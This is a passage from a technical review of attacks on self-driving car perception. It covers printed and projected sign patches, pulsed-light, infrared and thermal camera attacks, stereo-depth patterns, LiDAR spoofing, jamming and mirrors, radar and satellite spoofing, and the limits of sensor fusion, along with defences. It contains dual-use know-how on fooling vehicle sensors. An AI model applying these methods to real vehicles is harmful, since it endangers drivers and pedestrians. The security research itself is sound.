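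Such a car stores a sign after a single detection, so a hiding attack must succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an appearing attack needs to succeed only once. Suppose there are 20 such moments during an approach and their outcomes are independent. A hiding attack that succeeds 90% of the time at each moment hides the sign for the whole approach with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An appearing attack that succeeds only 10% of the time at each moment fakes a sign at least once with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

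Treating the 20 moments as independent is a simplification. Successive frames show nearly the same view of the sign in nearly the same light, so a pattern that works in one frame will probably work in the next. If all 20 moments always succeeded or failed together, the probabilities would return to 90% and 10%. On a real approach to a sign, they fall somewhere between those values and the ones calculated assuming independence.

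Wang and colleagues use the same multiplication to estimate how attacks would perform against sign memory. The number of moments is d/(vt), where d is the distance at which the detector first recognises the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the time it needs to store a detection. They measured printed stop-sign attacks outdoors at up to 30 metres, then averaged the estimates over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of up to one second.

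| Hiding attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success against sign memory |
|---|---:|---:|
| RP2, white-box | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB, white-box | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE, white-box | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| All three, transferred to six other models | 39.1% | 12.6% |

FTE hid the sign in 74.5% of frames at 25 to 30 metres but in only 3.1% at 15 to 20 metres, a gap that would not show in an average over all distances. An attacker trying to hide a sign would do better to optimise for the distance where the attack works worst than for the average.

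SIB's appearing version succeeded about a third as often per frame as its hiding version in the white-box tests, but its estimated success against sign memory was 87.6%. When transferred to other models, it reached 64.2%, compared with 12.4% for the hiding version.

Sign memory cannot fully explain why the attacks failed on the car park roof, because the one car without it also resisted all six patterns and the only car the attacks fooled has it. The low speed probably mattered too. By the study's formula, a car at 5 mph has six times as many chances to detect a sign as one at 30 mph, so hiding a sign was harder in these tests than it would be in traffic. Wang and colleagues call memory a potential major factor, and the manufacturers' private detectors may be another.

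### Newer attacks on signs and traffic lights

If faking is easier than hiding, the most worrying recent attack is DiffSign. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of it on two production cars. DiffSign steers a text-to-image model to generate a picture, such as a ghost or a panda on a sign-like shape, that a detector classifies as a sign chosen by the attacker. A second objective keeps the picture close to the attacker's description and discourages readable text such as "STOP". Of 121 people surveyed, 21% took the images for the real sign, and 41% thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life.

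Ma and colleagues optimised the pictures on YOLOv5 and drove each car past the printed posters ten times per scenario. In 97% of the passes, the car displayed a false 5 km/h limit or "children crossing" sign. They cleared the car's sign memory between runs so that earlier successes could not inflate the rate. The success rate for black-box hiding attacks on commercial cars was only 6.67%.

However, the researchers only watched the displays and did not test whether either car would slow down. A driver on a motorway would probably ignore a 5 km/h limit, but a car that adjusts its speed automatically might brake in front of traffic. In closed-loop simulation of one system, DiffSign's fake stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while patterns from two older attacks never did. The older SIB pattern was detected only at short range, too late to affect the car's decision.

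Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues put their camellia pattern on pedestrians' shirts in the CARLA simulator. They used the driving agent SimLingo, the only one of the 27 agents they considered that stopped properly at stop signs. The car never stopped when one pedestrian wore the pattern, or when two stood still, each wearing half of it. When the two walked alongside the car and stayed in its view, it stopped in five of ten runs. But it also stopped in three of ten when they wore an ordinary picture of the flower, and once when their shirts were plain. With so few runs, the difference between five and three could easily be due to chance, so the adversarial change to the picture may have contributed little.

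In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) place patches along the edge of a sign, away from the symbols drivers look at. They report success rates of up to 90% on sign classifiers and also photographed printed versions from different distances and angles. Success against a classifier is weak evidence of how the attack would affect a vehicle, because a classifier normally receives a picture already cropped to the sign, while a vehicle first has to detect the sign and may store it.

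*RACF* (2026) tested a stop-sign patch on the QCar 2, a small research car, and included braking in the test. Patches that covered at least 90% of the sign consistently caused missed or late braking. A patch that large hardly needs an adversarial pattern, since an opaque sheet might work just as well.

A red traffic light misread as green could send a car into crossing traffic. Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fool the Stoplight* that printed patches placed under traffic lights could make detectors report red as green. They demonstrated attacks on a mobile construction-site light in the laboratory and on fixed lights in a test area. The attacks targeted the detector, so it is still unknown how they would affect a car that also uses maps, other traffic or several views of the junction.

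### Lanes, false obstacles and road users

Lane keeping adjusts the steering continuously, so a lane attack may work without having to overcome a stored record like the one for signs. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites work by Sato and colleagues in which road patches resembling ordinary dirt made automated lane-centring systems leave the lane within a driver's reaction time. The timing matters because the main protection in these Level 2 systems is a driver who can take over.

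Lane detectors also make mistakes without an attacker. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) tested seven of them on simulated roads with shadows, reflections, damage and obstructions. Accuracy fell by 5.27 percentage points on average and by 19.07 at the highest severity. After a crash, investigators might therefore struggle to tell an attack that imitates a shadow from a real shadow.

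A pattern on another vehicle can stay in view for the whole journey, unlike one on the road, which is visible only briefly. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), an attacker's vehicle drives in front of the victim and displays patches prepared in advance for different manoeuvres. It estimates the victim's position and changes the patch to lead the victim towards a chosen destination, while both vehicles obey traffic lights and stop signs. In closed-loop simulation, the attack had high success rates against two driving agents, SimLingo and TCP, which turn camera images into driving commands largely within one network. An attacker would have to defeat more components in a system with a separate lane detector, tracker and route check.

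Faked obstacles can cause braking directly. *PHANTOM* (2025) used anamorphic images, flat pictures that look three-dimensional from one viewpoint, to create false obstacles for simulated cars at 20 to 50 mph. At 50 mph, the time between first detection and the risk of a collision fell to 0.18 seconds, in which a car travels 4 metres. The simulated car braked hard, which could cause a rear-end collision if other vehicles followed closely. Gupta and Passerone describe AdvRoad, a related attack whose posters blend into the road surface but make 3D detectors report objects there. Its designers validated it in physical tests.

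Hiding a person would be more dangerous than faking one. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a test in which a pedestrian with an A4 sheet fixed to their chest was filmed from inside a car moving at about 7 km/h. The detector reported the person with a confidence above 0.9 when the sheet was blank, but failed to detect them at all when it was printed with an adversarial pattern. The camera was a phone, and no driving system acted on the result.

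Automatic emergency braking might still have stopped that car. A printed pattern does not change a radar echo, so a system that brakes on radar alone would be unaffected. But many systems require the camera to confirm an obstacle before they brake hard, because radar also picks up harmless metal objects such as manhole covers. On such a car, hiding the pedestrian from the camera could prevent hard braking. None of the road tests with printed patterns described here measured the effect on emergency braking.

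### Retraining the model or removing the patch

Adversarial training gives modest and uneven protection against these attacks. Etim used computed shadows to make a classifier misread images of five real street signs. A version of the classifier retrained on shadowed signs still misread three of the five. On the simulated roads with shadows and damage, several standard training methods, including adversarial training, raised lane accuracy by an average of 1.24 percentage points, while a method developed for these illusions raised it by 4.23 points.

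*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a better result from a different kind of training, which transfers knowledge from a larger model that links images and text. The researchers attached two printed bars to a real 35 mph sign, covering about 19% of it, and photographed it from four distances. Four classifiers read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases with ordinary training and in 12 of 16 with the new method. The researchers had designed the bars on other models, so the attack was not adaptive. Retraining can also lower accuracy in normal driving, as it did in *Can't Slow Me Down*.

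Another approach is to find the patch and remove it before recognition. Ma and colleagues tried three such defences against DiffSign. With NAPGuard, which uses a second detector to find patches, the car's model still detected 97% of genuine signs, but DiffSign succeeded 83% of the time. SAC, which masks suspicious regions, reduced DiffSign's success rate to 58%. NutNet, which looks for content that differs statistically from normal images, reduced it to 44%, but the car's model then detected only 4% of genuine signs.

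Such defences work best when the patch stands out from an otherwise normal sign. DiffSign produces a complete, natural-looking picture, so there is no obvious patch to remove. Repairing a damaged sign may be easier. SafeSign, the method in *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), reconstructs the sign from several views. It raised average recognition accuracy by up to 54.8% against light-based attacks, including those using shadows and projectors.

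### A guarantee based on masks

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can change the model's answer. PatchCleanser is a certified defence for image classifiers that works by covering parts of the image. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied it to German road signs, assuming a single square patch that covers 2.4% of the image. They used 36 overlapping masks, arranged so that at least one hides the whole patch wherever the attacker puts it.

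1. The classifier reads the image 36 times, each time with a different mask. If all the readings agree, the defence accepts the answer.
2. If some readings disagree with the majority, the software repeats each of them with every possible second mask.
3. If a minority reading stays the same under every second mask, it becomes the answer. Otherwise, the majority reading does.

The proof applies to any sign that the classifier reads correctly under each mask alone and each pair of masks when no patch is present. If an attacker adds a patch to such a sign, at least one first mask covers the patch and gives the correct reading. That reading stays the same under every second mask because the patch remains covered. A wrong reading changes under at least one second mask, because that mask covers the patch and restores the correct reading.

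The condition is strict because 36 masks give 666 single masks and pairs, and one misreading voids the guarantee. On small signs, a mask can hide the digit that distinguishes 30 from 80. With one normally trained network, the researchers could not certify any of 651 speed limit images, so they retrained the classifiers on masked signs, with extra masks over the centre. The table gives the accuracy of their larger network, ResNet-50, on 2,000 images.

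| Test | Normal training | Training with masks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clean signs, no defence | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Clean signs, PatchCleanser | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| Clean signs with a guarantee | 4.8% | 60.0% |
| Attacked signs, no defence | 76.6% | 80.7% |
| Attacked signs, PatchCleanser | 74.6% | 85.7% |

The full defence raises the error rate on clean signs to one in 16, from about one in 125 with an undefended classifier. It also needs between 36 and 666 readings per sign. The second round begins only when readings disagree, and an attacker can cause disagreement with a patch. The defence could therefore become a target for a latency attack, unless the software limits how long it runs.

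The guarantee does not cover the two bars on the 35 mph sign, which form two patches and are far larger than the patches it covers, or a DiffSign poster, which fills the whole sign. The proof applies to a classifier that already has a picture of a sign, and does not ensure that the detector finds the sign. All the patches in the study were digital.

### Checking against earlier frames and old photographs

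A car could also require several matching detections before it stores a sign, much as object trackers do before they confirm a track. In the example with 20 independent moments, requiring three detections in a row cuts the appearing attack's chance of success from 88% to about 2%. But the same rule raises the hiding attack's chance from 12% to about 98%, because the car detects the hidden sign only one time in ten and would now have to do so three times in a row. A designer could set different rules for different signs, or have the car consult another source after a single detection.

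That source could be a record of the road from before the attack. For each of the five shadowed signs, Etim retrieved three past street-level photographs, some from as early as 2016, ran the classifier on them and the current image, and combined the results by vote. The vote gave the correct sign in all five cases, while adversarial training had corrected only two. A car that knows its route could fetch and classify the old images in advance, so the check would add almost no delay at the sign.

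Three old photographs that agree will always outvote one new image, so the method would correctly override an altered sign but would also override a recently lowered speed limit. New signs and most temporary signs at roadworks have no past images. Etim suggests a warning in such cases, which leaves the car or driver to decide which source to believe. The test included no legitimately changed signs, so it did not measure how often the check would be wrong in ordinary driving. It also assumed that the attacker could not falsify the car's position.

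Some cars may already check what their cameras detect against a map, but there is little public evidence of it. Wang and colleagues searched the websites and manuals of 13 car brands with camera-based sign recognition. For 12 of the brands, they found no mention of any source of sign information other than the camera.

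## Interfering with cameras, LiDAR and other sensors

An attacker can use light, heat or radio waves to disturb a sensor's measurements, so that its data no longer matches the scene. Even a model that handles its input perfectly will then miss a real obstacle or report one that does not exist. With a printed patch, by contrast, the camera correctly records a scene that the attacker has changed.

### Blinding and striping a camera

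A camera pixel can collect only a limited amount of light. Above that limit it outputs its maximum value, so a bright lamp or laser turns part of the image white and hides whatever is there. *An Anomaly Behavior Analysis Framework for Securing Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2023) cites early experiments in which Yan and colleagues attacked the cameras of a Tesla Model S this way.

Distance is the main problem for an attacker trying to blind a camera, because light from a lamp spreads out as it travels. A lamp twice as far away has to be about four times as bright to have the same effect. *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) concludes that an LED can blind a camera only in the dark and from within a few metres, and considers lasers more realistic. A laser beam stays narrow, but the attacker has to keep it on a small moving lens. Blinding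 is also easy to notice, since a large patch of pure white is rare in normal driving, and the car can then treat that camera as failed.

Attackers can interfere with a camera using a lamp that flickers too fast for people to see. Many cameras record an image row by row, so the lamp is on for some rows and off for others, which leaves stripes in the picture. Gupta and Passerone describe GhostStripe, an attack that uses this effect to make a model misread traffic signs. They also describe a test in which a mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign and a classifier read it as 80 km/h. Other attacks they describe use reflective patches that mislead sign recognition only when headlights shine on them.

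### Pulsed light and combined exposures

A single exposure cannot capture both a dark tunnel and its bright exit. Many cameras therefore take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them, a method called temporal high dynamic range (HDR). The merging software assumes that the lighting stays the same throughout. In September 2026, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, broke this assumption with a pulsed lamp. The light it adds to exposure b is proportional to

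Q_b = E · ∫ p(t) dt

where E is the lamp's brightness at the camera, p(t) is the strength of the pulse at time t, from 0 to 1, and the integral covers the time that exposure b lasts. In one commercial sensor design, the longest exposure takes 50 ms and the shortest 0.8 ms. The long one may collect several pulses while the short one collects none. The software then has to merge two contradictory versions of the scene, and the result can be darker than the original even though the attacker only added light.

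The researchers tested seven cameras, none made for cars, from 2 metres away in low light. Compared with a steady light of the same measured strength, the pulses removed at least 80% of the brightness in half the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and a third of those from a Wyze security camera. Images from three other cameras mostly became brighter. The pulses also removed at least half the brightness in 27% of frames from a camera that took only single exposures, so HDR merging doesn't explain every failure.

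For the driving test, Domeke and colleagues parked a car running openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and placed the lamp 3 metres directly in front of its camera. Openpilot normally displayed a red, blocked path when an object was ahead, but it displayed no path during the attack. The area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames, while the areas around a pedestrian and a speed limit sign became brighter and were affected mainly by glare. The researchers did not observe openpilot's internal detections, so it is unknown whether it had stopped detecting the objects or had only stopped drawing the path.

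A moving car would be a much harder target. In simulation, the effect fell sharply beyond about 10 metres, which a car covers in 0.7 seconds at 50 km/h. In simulated daylight, it never exceeded about 8%, even at the closest settings.

As a defence, the researchers compared the brightness of each exposure with a reference and left out any that deviated too far. In 756 simulated night scenes, this always removed the corrupted exposure and never rejected a clean one. The median error in the final picture's brightness fell from 60% to 13%. But the simulations corrupted only the longest of three exposures, and the defence might also reject exposures after a harmless sudden change in lighting. The unoptimised prototype took 109 ms per picture, longer than many developers allow for the whole processing chain. Cameras that capture all the exposures simultaneously avoid the timing gap.

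### Near-infrared light on traffic signs

Image sensors respond to near-infrared light, which people cannot see. Most colour cameras filter it out, but some manufacturers omit the filter to improve night vision. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026) projected infrared patterns onto signs so that an unfiltered camera recorded blotches where a person saw a normal sign. The black-box attack relied on a sign classifier's confidence scores.

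The attack could make the classifier read a speed limit sign as showing a lower or higher limit, or a stop sign as a speed limit sign. It succeeded in 80 to 100% of cases outdoors with nothing moving, depending on the attacker's goal, and in 84 to 98% from a vehicle moving at 30 km/h.

The outdoor tests took place at about 1,000 lux, the light of a heavily overcast day. Brighter surroundings obscure the pattern. In a digital version of the attack, one classifier misclassified other speed limits as the lowest one in 96% of attempts at 10 lux, 41% at 4,000 lux and 5% at 5,000 lux. Full daylight usually exceeds 10,000 lux, so the attack is suited to dusk, night and gloomy weather.

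Adversarial training and image smoothing, both general-purpose defences, only reduced the attack's success rate from 95% to between 62% and 68%. Zimmer and colleagues did better by counting the separate shapes on a sign, because the blotches add extra ones. This method detected 98% of the attacks on a stationary camera and 75% on a moving one, with almost no false alarms.

An infrared filter is a simpler defence, and Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) recommend one in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*. They attacked 12 sign recognition models from up to 20 metres with a display that uses moving lights to draw infrared pictures, which an attacker can change remotely. They also built a visible-light prototype, which the filter would not stop but people could see.

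### Heat sources and thermal cameras

Thermal cameras detect the heat that people, animals and objects give off, so they work in darkness and fog. Companies including Zoox and Nuro have fitted them to self-driving vehicles, though most cars have none. In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) found three weaknesses that an attacker can exploit with a heat source beside the road or on a vehicle ahead.

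One weakness of thermal cameras is the way they assign grey levels to temperatures. Suppose the objects in view span 32°C and the camera spreads that range evenly over 256 grey levels. Each degree gets eight levels, so a pedestrian 10°C warmer than the background stands out by 80. If a heat source stretches the range to 256°C, each degree gets only one level, the same pedestrian stands out by 10, and the detector may no longer find them.

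To prevent this, cameras give more grey levels to temperatures that are common in the scene. A widely used method, plateau equalisation, does so only if some temperature takes up more of the picture than a set limit. In a varied scene with buildings, cars and trees, every temperature may stay below that limit. The camera then returns to the even spacing in the example, and the heat source can degrade the image.

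The other two weaknesses create false obstacles. Thermal pixels drift, so the camera recalibrates itself every few minutes. If a person-shaped heat source stays in view during recalibration, for example while the car waits at a red light, it can leave an imprint that appears minutes after the source has gone. Heat can also reflect inside the lens and produce a ghost image in the shape of the source, and a detector may report this ghost as a second object.

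The researchers tested three thermal cameras, three detectors and two models that combine thermal and ordinary images. Stretching the temperature range cut the standard accuracy score for pedestrian detection by up to 50%. In driving tests at up to 40 km/h, detectors missed up to 100% of pedestrians, and attacks to create false obstacles succeeded up to 91% of the time.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues also changed the cameras' signal processing to recognise each condition and suppress its effects. This cut the loss of accuracy from 50% to 4% and removed all the false obstacles in their outdoor tests. The change acts before the model receives the picture, so, unlike retraining the detector, it could protect any model that uses the camera.

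### Repeating patterns and stereo depth

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side and estimates distance from the shift in an object's position between the two images. The shift, called disparity, is large for near objects and small for distant ones. The distance Z is

Z = fB / d

where f is the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the lenses and d the disparity in pixels. To find d, the software compares a small piece of one image with different positions in the other and picks the best match. On a striped surface, several positions match. *DepthVanish* (2025) explains that if the stripes repeat every s pixels, disparities of d + s and d − s fit about as well as d.

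For example, suppose fB is 100 and a car is 10 metres ahead, so the correct disparity is 10 pixels. If a pattern on the car repeats every 5 pixels, disparities of 5 and 15 pixels also match, which would put the car at 20 or 6.7 metres.

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used this ambiguity to control the estimated distance of real obstacles. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they made an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. They also tested a second commercial camera, two traditional matching algorithms, three neural networks and a model that combines stereo images with LiDAR, and found similar weaknesses in the neural networks. In a real driving setting, a half-second attack could trigger emergency braking in a popular driving framework. In CARLA simulations, the attack also appeared feasible at up to 40 km/h.

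In the driving test described in the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), a checkerboard-like pattern projected onto the back of a car made part of the car seem closer than it was. The demonstrated result was therefore unnecessary braking. Making the car ahead seem 20 metres farther away would be more dangerous, because the following car might brake too late. Fences and other regular structures can cause the same error without an attacker, so manufacturers have a reason to fix it even if they consider an attack unlikely.

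*DepthVanish* found that simply repeating a pattern does not always cause a large error in the distance estimate. A plain repeating patch on an object 7 metres away produced an estimate of 7.1 metres, and the researchers had to optimise the spacing to get a large error. The spacing may explain why the two studies differ, since *Illusion of Depth* traces the weakness to how a camera samples pixels and is calibrated. If so, a pattern that works for one camera and distance may fail at others.

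Existing defences did not stop the attack, so Bhupathiraju and colleagues developed one that checks how similar the candidate matches are. If several are almost equally good, the software can detect the ambiguity and avoid choosing a false distance. To defend neural networks, they had to modify the models themselves.

### False, missing and random LiDAR returns

If a LiDAR's laser pulse returns after a time t, the sensor calculates the distance as

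distance = ct / 2

where c is the speed of light. An object 30 metres away returns an echo after about 200 nanoseconds. If an attacker's pulse arrives after 100 nanoseconds, the sensor may record a point at 15 metres. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) explains that a basic sensor cannot distinguish the two, because it treats any light that arrives while it is waiting as an echo.

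To inject a false object into LiDAR data, an attacker has to place many false points in the right directions. In the earliest attacks, attackers recorded the sensor's pulses and sent them back, but the delay kept the false points from appearing closer to the sensor than the attacker was. Later attackers predicted the sensor's next pulses and replied before the real echoes, which allowed false points to appear closer.

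An attacker can hide a real object from LiDAR by shifting its points far into the distance, or so close that the software discards them. This requires precise timing. The high-frequency removal attack doesn't, because it sends so many pulses that a false one almost always drowns out the real echo, and random points replace the object. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) treats this as a form of jamming, since the remaining data is close to noise.

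Jamming is easier than injecting a convincing object but easier to notice. According to *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), jamming changes the density of points abruptly, and the effect ends when the interference stops. Removing a small group of points gives a monitor less to detect than scrambling the whole view. SlowLiDAR, described earlier, needs much finer control over the points than either.

Radio waves can also disrupt sensors. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) used electromagnetic interference to hide objects from a LiDAR on a vehicle moving at less than 10 km/h. The attack succeeded in 167 of 200 cases from within 4 metres. It requires less careful aiming than a laser, but the attacker has to stay very close.

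### Older and newer LiDARs on a moving car

Older LiDARs fire in a fixed pattern, so an attacker can predict where the next pulse will go. Many newer ones randomize the timing, which defeats attacks that depend on prediction. The high-frequency attack still works because it doesn't depend on the timing.

Some newer sensors also use pulse fingerprinting. Manufacturers keep the details secret, but researchers believe these sensors send pairs of pulses and accept only echoes with the same interval between them. The feature was designed to stop LiDARs on different cars from interfering with one another, and it also blocks much of the high-frequency attack. But if false pulses arrive fast enough, some pairs will have the right interval by chance.

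*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) presents an adaptive spoofing attack that uses knowledge of the sensor's scan to send pulses only when they matter. This lets the same laser fire more than 25 times as often without overheating. On three commercial LiDARs, the attack removed over 96% of the points in an area 20° wide and 16° high. At 20 metres, that area is about 7 metres wide, enough to cover a car.

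The same study provides the best test on a moving vehicle. Earlier experiments had reached at most 5 km/h and 15 metres. In this one, a roadside device tracked the LiDAR on a car driving at 60 km/h and began its attack from 110 metres away. The ordinary high-frequency attack hid the target object at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which the researchers give as the braking distance at that speed. This required keeping the device aimed at the LiDAR for more than 5 seconds. The adaptive attack succeeded every time until the car was 40 metres away. If the object reappeared at that point, a car with pulse fingerprinting might still have room to stop.

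The road was straight and flat, and the attackers knew the height of the sensor. In a separate test, Autoware drove the vehicle and crashed into a mock car that the attack had hidden. For safety, Sato and colleagues ran this test at only 5 km/h, at night on a private road. The tests therefore demonstrated the sensor attack at high speed but a crash only at low speed.

### Authenticating the light

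A stronger fingerprint would make chance matches rarer. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) describes an early proposal to modulate the laser with the output of an encryption circuit, so that an attacker could not make an object seem more than 30 cm closer than it is. The chip design in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC* (October 2026) randomly changes its fingerprint for every shot. The paper assumes the attacker knows how the defence works but cannot predict the next random choice, which is the right assumption for an adaptive attack.

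Sato and colleagues point out that making a fingerprint more elaborate by doubling its pulses also doubles the laser power, which could exceed the safe limit for human eyes. If the sensor instead spreads the same power over more pulses, it cannot detect objects as far away.

Rejecting false pulses also does not restore a real echo that they have drowned out. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* proposes a method for recovering the echo from the full waveform, the complete record of the light the sensor received over time. Ordinary LiDARs reduce this record to a few points before passing on the data, which leaves little to recover.

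### Mirrors, tape and a wrong position

Authenticating LiDAR pulses cannot stop an attack that uses a mirror to redirect the sensor's own light. A flat mirror deflects the pulse onto another object, and the sensor records that object as if it were behind the mirror. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) showed that mirrors can add false objects to the point cloud or hide real ones.

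Mirrors can also disturb localisation, in which the car estimates its position by comparing its LiDAR data with earlier scans or a map. *MirrorDrift* (2026) used a moving mirror to cause position errors of up to 6.03 metres on a recent automotive LiDAR with protection against interference. Laser attacks have caused similar errors on sensors without effective protection. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) shifted the estimated position of ground vehicles by more than 4.2 metres, over a lane's width, with all three localisation algorithms it tested. An error in the estimated position may make the car steer out of its lane, even without a false obstacle.

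In August 2026, researchers from Munich presented the perspective-shift attack. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, explains that the attacker has to put a particular kind of tape over a LiDAR or camera. An attacker could not do this to a moving car, but both sensors are on the outside, and the tape would keep working after the attacker left. Pulse fingerprinting would not help, because the LiDAR would still receive its own pulses. Inspecting the sensors before a journey could help, as could comparing their view with a known reference, such as a marked wall in a robotaxi depot.

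### Radar and satellite positioning

An attacker can jam radar by transmitting radio noise that buries the echoes, or spoof it by returning altered copies of the signal. Delaying the copies changes an object's apparent distance, and shifting their frequency changes its apparent speed. In 2016, Yan and colleagues tested jamming and spoofing on the radar and ultrasonic sensors of the Tesla Model S, but experiments that old are weak evidence about the radars in current cars.

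A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. These signals are so faint at ground level that a nearby transmitter can drown them out or replace them with false ones. A false position can make the car use the wrong part of its map. Europe's Galileo satellites now broadcast data that lets receivers verify the satellites' messages, but an attacker who rebroadcasts genuine signals with a delay may still pass that check. Comparing the calculated position with data from wheel speed and motion sensors can expose a sudden jump, though a slow drift is harder to detect.

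### Whether combining sensors solves the problem

Manufacturers often cite sensor fusion as a defence against such attacks. If a camera, a LiDAR and a radar each report whether there is an obstacle ahead, and the car accepts the majority result, fooling one sensor does not change that result. This works as long as all three can detect the obstacle and the attacker cannot fool two of them at once.

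With only two sensors, a disagreement does not reveal which one is wrong. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker has to fool both to hide a pedestrian, but can stop the car by making a phantom obstacle appear to one. If it brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, a phantom in one sensor does not stop it, but the attacker can hide a pedestrian by fooling just one. The designer has to decide which error is worse, and the answer may differ between a gentle slowdown and an emergency stop.

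Fusion often combines measurements instead of counting votes, and then one sensor can dominate. A standard method weights each distance by the inverse of its variance:

Z = (Z₁/σ₁² + Z₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Here Z₁ and Z₂ are the two measurements, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their typical errors. Suppose a car is 20 metres ahead. The camera correctly measures 20 metres with a typical error of 2 metres, but a spoofed LiDAR measures 30 metres with a typical error of 0.1 metres. The combined estimate is 29.98 metres, so the correct measurement has almost no influence. A check before the calculation could reject a 10-metre disagreement, but it would accept the LiDAR's measurement if the attacker shifted it by only 2 metres, because that difference is within the camera's normal error.

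The weights can also change with conditions. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of attacks that involve heat, reports that driving systems often give more weight to thermal detections when ordinary cameras lose contrast, so an attacker with a heat source would choose a dark or foggy night. In *The Heat is On*, combining thermal and ordinary images gave little protection. The fusion models' accuracy fell by up to 45%, almost as much as that of detectors using thermal images alone. These models merge features inside the network, with no guarantee that a disagreement between the two cameras will be detected.

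Domeke and colleagues note that radar and LiDAR may not be able to recover the colour of a traffic light, the content of a sign or the position of lane markings when the camera cannot. They also warn that a car may continue to rely on a corrupted camera's data if it arrives in the correct format and triggers no fault alarm.

### Attacks that keep the sensors in agreement

Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, tested whether fusion protects against LiDAR spoofing. Simple spoofing, which puts a false car on an empty stretch of road, usually failed because the camera detected nothing there. They then designed the frustum attack, which adds false points in front of or behind a real car, along the camera's line of sight.

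A single camera measures an object's direction well but its distance poorly. An attacker who targets only the LiDAR can exploit this by placing false points in the direction where the camera sees a car, so that the two sensors seem to agree. All eight algorithms tested were vulnerable, including five that combined LiDAR with a camera and three that used LiDAR alone. According to *WARNING*, a Duke University article about the research, a few well-placed points can shift the car's apparent position by several metres.

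An object with a suitable shape and surface can affect several sensors directly. Robophilosophy's *Malicious Attacks Against Autonomous Vehicles* quotes a study of an object designed to deceive camera, LiDAR and radar simultaneously. In a test on a real vehicle, two small objects of this kind continuously hid another vehicle from the perception system. This is a counterexample to the claim that an attacker cannot fool every sensor at once. Sensor fusion still helps, because the attacker had to design an object that works on all three sensors, whereas a lamp or a printed sheet may be enough against a camera alone.

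### Plausibility checks

Physics-based checks can add evidence that a second sensor of the same kind cannot. A solid car blocks laser pulses, so a LiDAR should measure few points behind it. If it measures many, the car may be fake. Real objects also move continuously, while an injected one may appear suddenly or jump. But an attacker can take such rules into account, and the frustum attack evaded the existing physics-based checks that Hallyburton and colleagues considered.

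To check its localisation, a car can compare the movement its LiDAR implies with the movement measured by its inertial sensors, which detect acceleration and rotation from inside the vehicle, where a laser cannot reach them. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) first strengthened the laser attack with false points that move over time, which made it work even in cities and indoors, where many real landmarks usually help a car track its position. Their inertial check detected the attack and greatly reduced the position error. Small inertial errors add up, so the car can rely on these sensors only for a limited time before it needs a trustworthy outside reference.

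Deleting every LiDAR point that fails a check could make an occupied road look empty, which is also a risk with TrackShield. Treating the space as unknown is safer, because the car can then slow down or rely on its other sensors. An attacker could still stop the car by jamming its LiDAR, though that is usually better than a collision.

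## False data from other vehicles

A vehicle that accepts perception data from other vehicles also depends on their sensors and software. An attacker who controls one of those vehicles can change the data after the sensor has recorded it, and so needs no laser or printed patch.

A car's own sensors cannot detect a cyclist hidden behind a parked van or around a corner. Cooperative perception addresses this by letting another car, or a camera on a pole, report the cyclist by radio if it has a clear view.

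### Three forms of sharing

Vehicles can share raw data, intermediate features or finished detections. These correspond to early, mid and late fusion inside a single vehicle.

Raw LiDAR data gives the receiver the most information, but one frame can be 4 MB. At ten frames per second, each sender would need 320 Mbit/s, far more than the radio channels for such messages can carry. Intermediate features are smaller. To produce them, the sender's neural network turns its LiDAR points into a grid seen from above, with a set of numbers for each cell. The receiver merges this grid with its own before detecting objects. Finished detections are the smallest because they list only each object's position, size and speed, but they leave out faint evidence that the receiver could have combined with its own.

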